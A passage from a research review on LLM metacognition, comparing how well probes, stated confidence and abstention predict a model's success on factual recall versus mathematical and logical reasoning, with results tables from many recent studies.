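The GSM1K result is the least certain, and none of its differences was statistically significant. Each pair of models disagreed on only 142–216 problems, so an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04–0.05, which is larger than most of the advantages on factual questions. The negative numbers are probably exaggerated, because the researchers compared each model with the best of several outsiders, and when scores are noisy, the highest is likely to be partly due to luck.

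MATH is much better evidence. Each pair of models among Gemma, Llama and Qwen 2.5 disagreed on 2,519–2,967 MATH problems, while Gemma and Llama disagreed on 1,592 HotpotQA questions. An advantage as large as the one on HotpotQA should therefore have shown up on MATH.

However, the length limit also differed between subjects. The models could write at most 32 tokens on factual questions but up to 2,048 on mathematics, which left room for a full chain of thought. On mathematics, the probes therefore had to predict the result of a long solution before the model had begun it. A private signal might appear only once the model has chosen a method or made a mistake, and these probes would not detect it.

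HotpotQA also complicates the contrast between recall and inference. The study counts it as recall, but many of its questions require inference, and all four models had a significant private advantage on it. The advantage may therefore depend on whether a question requires stored facts, rather than on whether it requires inference. HotpotQA alone can't settle this, because models may answer some of its questions without combining facts.

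Most of the models had 7–9 billion parameters. At its best layer, the one larger model had a clear private advantage only on HotpotQA. Its advantage on TriviaQA was also significant when averaged over layers. One larger model is not enough to tell whether private signals shrink as models grow.

### What models state about themselves

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether models' statements about what they can answer show privileged self-knowledge. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question correctly. The six benchmarks cover general knowledge (SQuAD without its passages), academic subjects (MMLU-Pro without its answer options), legal contracts, two levels of competition mathematics (MATH and Omni-MATH) and scientific programming.

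Yes-or-no answers are hard to compare across models because some models answer "yes" far more readily than others. Suppose two models rank 100 questions by difficulty in the same order, but one answers "yes" to the easiest 80 and the other only to the easiest 30. The ordinary correlation between their answers is 0.33. Tetrachoric correlation corrects for this difference by assuming that each model answers "yes" when a hidden, continuous level of confidence is above its own threshold. It then estimates the correlation between the two models' hidden levels, which is 1 in this example.

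Factor analysis estimates how many separate scales are needed to account for the correlations among all the models. A single scale accounted for 55% of the variance on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro, so the models largely agree on which factual questions are hard and differ mainly in their thresholds. The first scale accounted for only 25% on MATH. Moran and Whiting treat their factor results for mathematics and programming as exploratory because those data don't fit the method's assumptions.

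The presence of more than one scale could reflect some self-knowledge in each model, or only noise. To find out which, Moran and Whiting checked whether differences in confidence between two models match differences in their results. If the models have self-knowledge, then when Claude answers "yes" to a question and Gemini answers "no", Claude should be more likely to get it right. They measured this pairwise calibration with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the match is perfect.

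The average tau was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. These small values can arise without any knowledge of particular questions, because a model that is stronger and more confident overall will produce a positive tau. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, tau fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH.

They also compared each model's own confidence with the average answer of all the models. For one typical model per benchmark, they asked the confidence question 20 times and used the share of "yes" answers as its confidence.

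| Benchmark and model | AUROC, own confidence | AUROC, average of all models |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |

The average did better or about as well every time, as the general ranking of problems did for Metcalfe and Wiebe's students. But averaging over many judges reduces noise, so neither result proves that the models or the students lack knowledge specific to themselves.

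The shared sense of difficulty isn't especially accurate either. On SQuAD, the main scale of confidence correlated at 0.59 with the main scale of performance. Excluding questions that nearly all the models got right or nearly all got wrong, or on which nearly all gave the same confidence answer, lowered the correlation to 0.23 on SQuAD and from 0.21 to zero on MATH.

### Why mathematics looked like an exception

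On MATH, tau stayed positive even between models of similar accuracy, which seemed to show that models know which problems suit them. Moran and Whiting traced this to the brief explanation that the confidence question asked for before the yes or no. Models trained to reason often used the explanation to solve the problem, and could then base their confidence on the attempt.

To detect this, Moran and Whiting flagged explanations that had at least three of five features, such as numbered steps, mathematical notation and phrases like "which gives". They also split the pairs of models by type of training. The median tau was 0.129 when only one model in the pair was trained to reason, but tau was not statistically significant when both or neither were.

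The reasoning models had turned a prospective judgement into something closer to a retrospective one. Their confidence was more informative, but that doesn't show they could foresee their success. Moran and Whiting take the lack of a signal between two reasoning models as further evidence that these models compute instead of introspecting. This inference is less convincing, because two models could still learn different things from attempting the same problem. If both models solve most of the problems, there may also be too few differences between them to measure.

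The models could have done the same on factual questions, by recalling the answer in the explanation. The detector would miss this, because it only detects signs of mathematical work. Such recall would tend to add private information, though, and Moran and Whiting found none on the factual benchmarks, so the possibility doesn't weaken that result.

### Do the two studies conflict?

*Masked by Consensus* found a private signal about facts and Moran and Whiting did not, but both findings can be right. A probe learns from thousands of marked answers which activation patterns go with correct ones. A model asked to state its confidence has had no such training on its own results and may not use everything its activations contain.

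Yes-or-no answers could also hide a weak signal. Suppose two equally accurate models get different results on 20% of questions and, independently, state different confidence on 20%. Both happen on only 4%. If the more confident model does better on 55% of these, tau is about 0.02. Even if it does better on all of them, tau is only about 0.19. A private signal as weak as the one in the activations could therefore easily go unnoticed, especially when the comparison includes only the few pairs of models with similar accuracy.

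The two studies agree on the main points. Both found that most of what predicts a model's success is common to many models, and neither found that a model, before it starts working, can predict its success in mathematics better than an outsider can. The studies used almost entirely different models, so their agreement is more persuasive.

### What is left to transfer

A model's awareness of which facts it knows may transfer little to reasoning if that awareness relies partly on information only the model has, while an outside observer can judge how hard a reasoning problem is. The private information seems to be whether this particular model has stored a fact and can retrieve it, which is a weak predictor of whether it will solve a problem that states everything it needs.

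The public part could transfer in principle, but what makes a question hard differs between the two kinds of question. In another experiment in *Masked by Consensus*, the researchers replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns, then trained probes on the resulting activations. These probes kept 54–75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, where a word like "eigenvalue" indicates an advanced topic. They fell to chance on GSM1K, where a phrase like "savings account" doesn't reveal how many steps a problem takes. This helps explain why the direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from trivia worked poorly on word problems.

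Moran and Whiting found a similar divide in the models' written explanations of their confidence. They trained a simple classifier to predict success from features of these explanations, such as length and hedging words. The classifier transferred between the two mathematics benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68, and from SQuAD to the legal questions (0.67), but not from the legal questions to SQuAD (0.51). It performed near chance when transferred between mathematics and either SQuAD or the legal questions. The signs of doubt that accompany errors in these explanations therefore seem to differ between recall and calculation.

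This argument applies best to mathematics before the model has written anything. It is weaker for inference that depends on stored facts, such as naming the birthplace of a film's director, because success still depends on what the particular model remembers. The private advantage on HotpotQA suggests that the model's activations carry some information about this. If a private signal does transfer from recall to inference, it is most likely to appear in questions like these.

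## Is stated confidence as informative about reasoning as about facts?

People who use a commercial model can rarely see its activations, but they can ask how sure it is or let it decline to answer. In some tests that do this without training the models on confidence, models judge whether they are right roughly as well on reasoning questions as on factual ones. In others, they do somewhat worse on reasoning. The gap is often no larger than the gap between different kinds of factual questions.

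### Thirty-three models on one exam

The broadest comparison comes from Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026). He sorted MMLU's subjects into six groups beforehand and drew 250 multiple-choice questions from each. He then gave all 1,500 questions to 33 models and asked for an answer followed by a confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt did not ask the models to work through a problem first. The table gives the AUROC for each group, averaged over all the models and for recent models from three large developers.

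| Subject group | Average of 33 models | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 0.852 | 0.841 | 0.818 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.778 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 0.825 | 0.776 | 0.747 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.640 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 0.816 | 0.640 | 0.649 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 0.780 | 0.645 | 0.539 |

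Applied knowledge, which includes law, medicine and accounting, came first in all 500 random resamplings of the questions. Formal reasoning and natural science were each in the bottom two in more than 90% of them. The models were least accurate on the applied questions (83%) and most accurate on the humanities (92%), so accuracy does not explain this order in any simple way. Cacioli suggests that applied questions tend to have answers tied to specific facts, which a model either has or lacks, while on a formal problem a model can take plausible steps towards a wrong answer. He offers this as a hypothesis because he did not look inside the models.

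The comparison closest to recall versus inference is between factual recall and formal reasoning. The gap there is only 0.048, which is not statistically significant after Cacioli corrects for comparing 15 pairs of groups. Confidence was more informative about factual recall in 20 models and about formal reasoning in 12, with one tie.

The subjects within each group are also only loosely related. If each group drew on a distinct ability, models with informative confidence in one subject should tend to have it in the group's other subjects. Cacioli found that the average correlation between subjects was 0.17, both within groups and across them.

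Cacioli warns against reading much into a single model's results, such as the findings that GPT-5.4's confidence looks nearly useless for formal reasoning and that Opus 4.7's looks more informative there than on factual recall. Strong models make few errors, and half of the scores for a single model and group are based on 20 errors or fewer. When he split the questions randomly into halves, a model's pattern across the six groups in one half was only weakly correlated with its pattern in the other (the median correlation was 0.16). The models' overall AUROCs were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.87.

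Averaging over a developer's models removes some of this noise. The eight Claude models average 0.73 on factual recall and 0.76 on formal reasoning. Four OpenAI models, excluding a fifth that usually failed to give a confidence, average 0.77 and 0.60. All of them answered the same questions, so a few odd questions could still skew a whole family's averages. Even so, the difference between the two families suggests that the gap between recall and reasoning may depend on how developers train a model as well as on the kind of question. Cacioli collected the answers in March and April 2026, so the atlas doesn't show whether the gap persists in later models.

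### Gaps between one kind of fact and another

A gap between facts and reasoning means little if confidence differs just as much between kinds of facts in how informative it is. Cacioli tested for such differences in a signal-detection study, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*. He put 5,000 trivia questions to four models with 7–9 billion parameters and used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the measure of confidence. For each of six subjects, he calculated the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that this confidence removed.

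| Model | Science and technology | Best subject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.35 (sports) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.30 (pop culture) |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 0.26 | 0.33 (pop culture) |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.08 | 0.28 (pop culture) |

Across the four models' overall results, an increase of 0.1 on this measure goes with an increase of about 0.06 in AUROC. By that rough conversion, the gap between a model's best and worst trivia subjects is about 0.04–0.12 in AUROC. The atlas's gap of 0.048 between factual recall and formal reasoning is at the low end of that range. The trivia gaps are slightly inflated by comparison, because the best and worst of six noisy scores will lie further apart than two groups chosen in advance. Still, a gap of 0.048 doesn't need an explanation specific to reasoning.

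Science and technology was the weakest subject for all four models, even though these were trivia questions. The atlas's low score for natural science may therefore be due as much to the subject as to any need for inference.

How the model is asked seems to matter too. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved very differently on two small question sets in *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026). On 24 questions, such as how many stations the New York subway has, its confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 rose with its accuracy (rank correlation 0.55). On 12 factual questions, such as who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics, it gave a confidence of 100 eleven times and 95 once, and got eight right. With so many ties, its AUROC on the second set can be at most 0.63. The second set is very small, but it shows that a model's confidence can be almost uninformative when no reasoning is involved.

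### Ratings before and after the answer

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to state their confidence before answering. The study used 1,800 questions in each of three areas, selected so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. This limits how much differences in accuracy can distort the comparison. The table gives the average AUROCs.

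| Models | Facts | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Five open models | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Confidence was about equally informative on facts and mathematics, but not very informative on either. The logic results were opposite for the two groups of models, and they are hard to interpret because the logic set combines riddles with common-sense questions, many of which depend on stored knowledge. The commercial models may also have started solving the riddles while rating their confidence, as reasoning models did with mathematics problems in Moran and Whiting's study.

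Stated confidence can score equally well on facts and mathematics even when the model's activations contain more information about its success on one than the other. In the open models, the best linear probe on the activations before the answer had an AUROC 0.11 higher than stated confidence on facts, but only 0.05 higher on mathematics. The activations thus seem to contain more information about success on facts, but the models' stated confidence does not reflect the difference.

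The clearest evidence that models judge their answers better on facts than on reasoning comes from *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026). Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks, then rated themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, their ability and the effort the question required. Even with the most informative scale for each kind of task, the ratings separated right from wrong answers better on retrieval tasks than on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning. The analysis adjusted for differences between models and for whether a task came from the standard or the hard set. This controls only coarsely for difficulty, so some of the gap could still come from differences in accuracy between the two kinds of task.

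The most informative scale also differed by task. It was most often confidence or ability for retrieval, and effort for most complex reasoning tasks. Effort ratings remained informative across the tasks as a whole after controlling for question and response length. This fits the idea that judging an inference involves estimating how much work it takes, which matters less for retrieving a fact. Studies that measure only confidence may therefore underestimate how much models can report about their reasoning.

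### Letting models act on their confidence

A model may state a confidence that sounds right without using any internal signal. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore made models act on their confidence. In his Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions alone. It later sees each question again and can answer it or pass it to a teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them. The prompt shows how the teammate did on earlier questions, so the model can estimate the teammate's skill. A model with a usable sense of its own chances should tend to pass the teammate the questions it got wrong the first time.

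Ackerman tested reasoning with 447 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and knowledge of facts with 500 SimpleQA questions on a wide range of topics. GPQA is multiple-choice and SimpleQA asks for short answers, so he also made a version of each in the other format, which made the comparison unusually fair. In the multiple-choice versions, the models' average accuracy was 48%, and it differed by only 0.1 percentage points between facts and reasoning.

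Ackerman measured the correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it had been right the first time, after controlling for cues such as topic, question length and how hard people rated the question. The correlation was positive for many of the 17 models but never exceeded 0.3, and it did not differ significantly between facts and reasoning (*p* = 0.32). He also tested whether the decisions followed the model's original uncertainty, measured by how widely it had spread its probability over the four options. The highest correlation here was nearly 0.5, and again facts and reasoning did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.59).

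With such weak correlations, a modest gap between facts and reasoning could easily go undetected in the game. GPQA questions also require much scientific knowledge, so they do not test inference alone. But a large advantage for facts should have been visible, and Ackerman had expected one because people seem to know immediately whether they know a fact.

His earlier interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, shows that question format can make models seem to judge their reasoning better than their factual knowledge. Eight of 11 models gained accuracy by choosing which multiple-choice reasoning questions to answer, but only two gained on short-answer factual questions. Models did much worse when the reasoning questions required short answers, and several that had failed on facts succeeded when the factual questions were multiple-choice.

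Some models also lost points for reasons that had little to do with self-knowledge. GPT-4o answered too readily, Claude 3 Haiku passed on too many questions, and a DeepSeek model changed too many right answers to wrong ones between rounds. The differences between question sets were much smaller when Ackerman used the correlation between decisions and first-round results as the measure.

A model's actions and its stated confidence may draw on different things. Cacioli compared the atlas with a separate test in which 20 of the same models bet on their answers and chose whether to keep or withdraw them. The rank correlation between the models' AUROCs in the two tests was zero. The tests differed in both their questions and the form of judgement, so it is unclear which explains the lack of correlation. But we can't assume that Ackerman's result about actions also holds for stated confidence,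 or vice versa.

### Do models mistake memory for reasoning ability?

In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) argue that models' confidence in their ability to reason about a problem comes from having memorised solutions to similar problems. They had each of four models invent 136 tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that it was confident it could solve, then confirm that confidence in a second prompt. They then made three altered versions of each task. A language model swapped technical terms for equivalents from the same field, translation software put the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and a program changed every number by about 15% and reordered lists. Finally, the model had to solve each altered task or declare it beyond its abilities.

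GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 withdrew their claim on 79% of the altered tasks, Mistral Large on 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 46%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had based their original confidence on memorised material.

The experiment shows that these claims depend heavily on how a task is presented, and familiarity is a plausible reason. It doesn't establish that models mistake recall for reasoning ability. A model that made this mistake would keep claiming that it could solve the altered tasks and then fail at them, but these models often withdrew the claim. The scores also don't measure whether the solutions were right, so a withdrawal could be needless caution or good judgement.

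The models may also have changed their verdicts because some altered tasks no longer made sense. For example, if 60% of patients get one drug and 40% get another, raising both numbers by 15% makes them add up to 115%. Kale and Nadadur checked a tenth of the samples by hand as they refined the procedure, which would not catch every such case. Other changes may have been random. Every task began as one the model had called solvable, so verdicts could change in only one direction, and any random change would count as withdrawal. Giving the models the unaltered tasks with the same final prompt would show how often their verdicts change at random.

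Some of the figures are also inconsistent. A second score is the share of pairs that received different verdicts, where each pair is two versions of the same task and the original counts as a version. The paper reports that Mistral withdrew its claim on 96% of the altered science tasks. That implies a share of at least 0.48, but the paper gives 0.34.

A more direct test would give a model familiar and altered problems of equal difficulty and check whether it is more overconfident on the familiar ones.

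### Partial memory and admitting defeat

*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares models whose accuracy comes from different sources. The experiments include partly degrading a model's memory, cutting its reasoning short and giving it evidence to reason from. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in overconfidence. Partial or outdated memory led to much more overconfidence than either complete ignorance or reasoning from supplied evidence.

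This result suggests that recall can be harder for a model to judge than reasoning. It fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that a model's internal state is similar whether it retrieves the right fact or a wrong but associated one. The outcome of a comparison may therefore depend on which facts a study includes. Recall should look easy to judge when the questions are about people the model has never come across, and hard when they are about facts that have changed since training. However, these findings concern overconfidence, not how well models rank their answers.

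Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models report that a question is too hard for them. In their benchmark, UA-Bench, a model reasons step by step and then answers the question, labels it as having no definite answer, or labels it as beyond the model's abilities. The answerable knowledge questions normally require a web search, which the models could not use, and the answerable reasoning questions are olympiad mathematics. A model scores well at recognising its limits if it labels the answerable questions that it fails to solve as beyond its abilities, and doesn't use that label for questions that have no definite answer.

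The ten models tested without a thinking mode averaged 37 out of 100 on knowledge and 51 on reasoning, while the eight tested in thinking mode averaged 38 and 35. Individual scores varied widely. On reasoning, GPT-5 mini scored 90 and the thinking version of Qwen3 235B scored 0, though its non-thinking version scored 85. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning may lead models to treat every problem as solvable, and to treat the question as faulty when they fail to find a solution.

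These scores can't show whether models are better at judging their own knowledge or their own reasoning. The score has no penalty for giving up on questions the model could have solved, so a model that gave up on every answerable question could get full marks. Accuracy also differed widely, at no more than 32% on knowledge questions and up to 90% on reasoning questions. Many of the knowledge questions require combining several facts, so they test inference as well as recall.

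### What a difference in level can show

Even a firmly established gap between how informative confidence is about facts and about reasoning would not show whether a model uses the same signal for both, because a single cue can be more informative about one kind of question than the other. Equal scores would not settle this either. The open models that Kale tested had an AUROC of about 0.6 on both facts and mathematics, but they could have judged facts by the familiarity of a name and mathematics by the length of the problem.

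In Cacioli's atlas, models that judge their factual answers well show some tendency to judge their reasoning well too. The correlation between AUROC on factual recall and on formal reasoning is 0.38 across 32 models, again excluding the one that usually gave no confidence. Most of this correlation comes from four Gemma 3 models whose confidence was close to uninformative overall. Without them, it is 0.14.

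Noise in the scores will have lowered both figures, as it does in studies of people, so the true correlation could be moderate. But a correlation could also arise without a shared signal. For example, a developer that trains its models to use the whole confidence scale might improve their scores on both kinds of question, even if the models judge each kind from different cues.

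## What changes when the model reasons before it judges itself?

Once a language model has written out its reasoning, it can check that work instead of predicting whether it will succeed. Similarly, it is hard to tell in advance whether one will find the factors of 8,051, but anyone who thinks of 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the answer. A model could therefore be good at checking its reasoning and still have little idea beforehand of what it can infer.

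A model can't check a recalled fact by repeating a calculation, but it can look for conflicts with other things it remembers. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked an open reasoning model where the Fitzwilliam Museum is. The model settled on Cambridge, then considered Oxford but rejected it because the museum there is the Ashmolean. Checking might therefore improve a model's judgement of both its recall and its inference.

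### Confidence before and after the answer

Kale asked models for their confidence again after they had answered. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Models | Facts, before | Facts, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Five open models | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Kale reports that answering first improves self-judgment most in mathematics, but this result depends on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose forecasts in mathematics were no better than chance. GPT-5.4 gained about as much on facts as on mathematics, and the open models gained slightly more on facts. Probes on the open models also improved slightly more on facts. Reading the activations after the answer instead of before it raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.76 on facts and from 0.63 to 0.67 on mathematics.

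The difference is larger when researchers train models to state their confidence. Finlay and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems using several methods. A method that trained only a forecast gave an AUROC on new problems of 0.68 for the smaller model and 0.51 for the larger one. Their own method, which also trains confidence after the answer, gave 0.81 and 0.80. With the forecast-only method, the larger model still had an ECE of only 0.023, probably because it gave nearly the same number every time.

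This comparison puts forecasting at a disadvantage, since a forecast can't distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem. Forecasts are also harder to train. The training method rewards attempts that score better than others at the same problem, but the forecasts for all those attempts have the same target. Similar forecasts therefore get similar rewards, which gives the model little to learn from. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the forecasts collapsed to a few values.

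### Probing the answers a model considers on the way

Reasoning models often reach an answer, reconsider it and try again. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's activations indicate which of these intermediate answers are correct. It covers six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

They split each model's reasoning into paragraphs and started a new segment wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". They then used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract the answer from each segment and compare it with the correct one. If a segment had no answer, they merged it with a neighbouring segment that did. They saved the last-layer activations at the end of each segment and trained a probe on them to predict whether the answer was right. The probe could be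 a small neural network, but a linear probe often did as well.

The table shows how well probes for one of these models did on four sets of problems. The model is a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. GSM8K and MATH are the school and competition problems from earlier sections, AIME is a harder mathematics competition, and KnowLogic has multiple-choice logic questions. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the ECE in brackets.

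| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The probes for GSM8K and MATH worked almost equally well on each other's problems. On AIME they ranked answers fairly well, but their probabilities were far off. The AIME results are rough because the test set had only 30 problems. When the team trained and tested probes on the same kind of problem, expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.01 and 0.14 across all six models.

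Zhang and colleagues conclude that probes do not transfer reliably from logic to mathematics. In the table, the loss is mostly in calibration. By the conversion used earlier for the trivia direction, the logic probe kept about 80% of the separation between right and wrong answers on GSM8K and 65% on MATH, whereas the trivia direction kept about 25% on GSM8K. Results varied across the six models, with the logic probe's AUROC ranging from 0.61 to 0.84 on GSM8K and from 0.73 to 0.89 on MATH.

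A signal for checking may therefore transfer between kinds of reasoning better than a signal for forecasting transfers from trivia to word problems. But the difference may also arise because logic and mathematics are more alike than trivia and mathematics. The study had no factual questions, so it can't show whether a probe that learned to check facts would also work on reasoning. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on answers to trivia questions, tested them on mathematics, and found little transfer beyond what output probabilities already provided.

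### Is the probe checking the work?

A probe could reach a high AUROC on intermediate answers by detecting how hard the problem is rather than whether the work is right. Suppose half of the answers come from easy problems, where 95% are right, and half from hard ones, where 50% are right. A probe that only distinguished easy problems from hard ones would reach an AUROC of 0.78, not far below the 0.82–0.84 in the table.

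The best evidence that the probes use more than difficulty comes from reading the activations partway through a segment. For the Llama model on MATH, the probe's predictions were right 65% of the time a tenth of the way through, 69% halfway, 74% just before the end and 79% at the end. A problem's difficulty doesn't change during the segment, so a probe that detected only difficulty should not improve so much in the last few lines. But the early predictions suggest that a good part of the signal is present before the model reaches the answer.

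Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model early, taking an intermediate answer as final once its score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the model used 19% fewer tokens on MATH and was right just as often (88.6%). With 0.85, it used about 24% fewer and was right 88.2% of the time. With 0.8, it was right 87.4% of the time, compared with about 82.5% when it stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers and used a similar number of tokens.

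They take the savings as evidence that the model holds information about correctness and fails to use it efficiently. This is plausible, but a probe that only recognised easy problems could produce some of the same savings by stopping the model early on those. Training may also never have rewarded the model for stopping early.

### Following a probe through the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues read the activations at the end of each segment, whereas Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, follow a probe's score from token to token. They call the resulting curve a trajectory, describe it by features such as its mean, its trend and how often it crosses that mean, and train a second classifier on these features. They test the method on predicting harmful responses and wrong answers in mathematics, using seven reasoning models.

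The score from a single token's activations can be very noisy. In the tests on harmful responses, it changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team therefore combined the activations of all tokens so far by keeping the highest value of each of the probe's internal features. The trajectory follows this combined score as the text grows, while the static probe gives a single score for the whole text.

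Mathematical errors were much harder to predict than harmful responses. The static probe's AUROC was 0.66–0.76 on MATH and 0.31–0.76 on GSM8K. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that correctness in mathematics is harder to find in the activations. Their training data may also explain the result. They trained the mathematics probe on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with marked errors, by putting each solution into a templated question about whether it was wrong. The probe was therefore trained on activations from models reading other people's or models' solutions, but tested on the models' own errors. Zhang and colleagues trained on each model's own answers and got better results on the same two datasets. Strict grading also lowered the GSM8K scores for one model, which often put its answers in the wrong format.

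The trajectory added information within a dataset. When the second classifier was trained on six of MATH's seven topics and tested on the seventh, its AUROC was 0.063 higher on average than the static probe's, and it did better in 38 of 49 cases. Between datasets, the gain depended on how strong the static probe was. The trajectory did not improve transfer in either direction between GSM8K and MATH for the five Qwen and Llama models, whose static probes were stronger on GSM8K. For the two Gemma models, whose static probes were weakest on GSM8K, it raised AUROC on that dataset by 0.24 and 0.57.

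Across the seven models, the gain had a correlation of −0.93 with the static probe's AUROC on GSM8K and −0.89 on MATH. A strong negative correlation is partly expected, because the gain is the trajectory's score minus the static probe's score. If the trajectory classifier did equally well on every model, the correlation would be exactly −1. Still, the figures suggest that a trajectory can help a probe that fails on new problems but adds little to one that already works.

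For mathematics, the trajectory classifier did nearly as well with the first 5% of the reasoning as with all of it, while for harmful responses it kept improving as it was given more. The model has usually done little of the mathematical work in the first 5%, so the mathematics classifier seems to be closer to forecasting than to checking. It relied mostly on how erratic the score was, which could be a sign that the problem is difficult for the model.

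### Does reasoning help a model judge its facts?

*Read Your Own Mind* tests this by controlling how long a model reasons. Podolak and Verma gave a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model 270 questions, most of which required either retrieving a fact or doing mathematics. They either cut the reasoning off at a set length or added "Wait," to make the model continue. They then asked the model for its answer and how confident it was.

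With no reasoning, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.66 on facts and 0.59 on mathematics. With about 220 tokens of reasoning per question, it rose to 0.84 and 0.73. In mathematics, accuracy also rose, from 27% to 56%, which makes the rise in AUROC harder to interpret. On facts, accuracy hardly changed (51% and 53%), so the model became better at judging its answers without getting many more of them right.

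*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* reports the same on a larger scale. It compares six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same base, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, two factual and four reasoning-heavy. All the models had to reason step by step, assess their confidence and choose one of ten levels. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. Two of the reasoning models have identical results throughout, probably because of a copying error, but they still did better in 27 of 30 comparisons if one of the two is left out.

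Without those two models, the average gain in AUROC is 0.04 on the factual sets and 0.03 on the others. The gain on facts doesn't depend on knowing more. On one factual set, a reasoning model was right less often than its counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

To find out which part of the reasoning matters, the researchers had GPT-4.1 edit one model's reasoning about factual questions, then asked that model again for its answer and confidence. The reasoning GPT-4.1 edited already lacked the section on confidence.

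| Reasoning given to the model | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| No section on confidence | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Also no alternatives or backtracking | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Also no "maybe" or "I think" | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| None | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

The study concludes that exploring alternatives and backtracking matter most. This is clearly true for calibration, which became much worse without them. The evidence for discrimination is weaker, because removing them lowered AUROC on one set and slightly raised it on the other. Removing hedging words made the model more overconfident but better at ranking its answers.

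Models without special training in reasoning can benefit too. One non-reasoning model's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.63 to 0.80 when it was given three examples of a reasoning model's work. But when the study made reasoning models continue past the point where they would have stopped, their calibration did not reliably improve.

Checking an answer by reasoning therefore seems to let a model judge both what it can recall and what it can infer. This doesn't require a single internal signal for both, because the model can apply the same procedure to different evidence. It can check a recalled answer by looking for another museum that could be the answer, and an inferred one by looking for an arithmetic mistake.

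### Where the information comes from

Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no hidden sense of its own confidence to report, and that it has to explore possible answers before it can judge them. In support, they compare stated confidence with semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. They asked each question ten times without reasoning, which took about as many tokens as one answer with 220 tokens of reasoning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.89 on facts and 0.86 on mathematics, so many short attempts were at least as informative as one longer one. (On mathematics, the two methods judged quite different answers, since the short attempts were right only 25% of the time.)

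They also gave the model's reasoning to GPT-4o mini, which had to predict the final answer. GPT-4o mini's uncertainty about its prediction separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the model's own stated confidence. Some of this performance may come from GPT-4o mini's own knowledge, because it was told to add the correct answer to the list of candidates. But the result suggests that reasoning puts much of the relevant information into the text, where another model can use it. More accurate confidence after reasoning is therefore not evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

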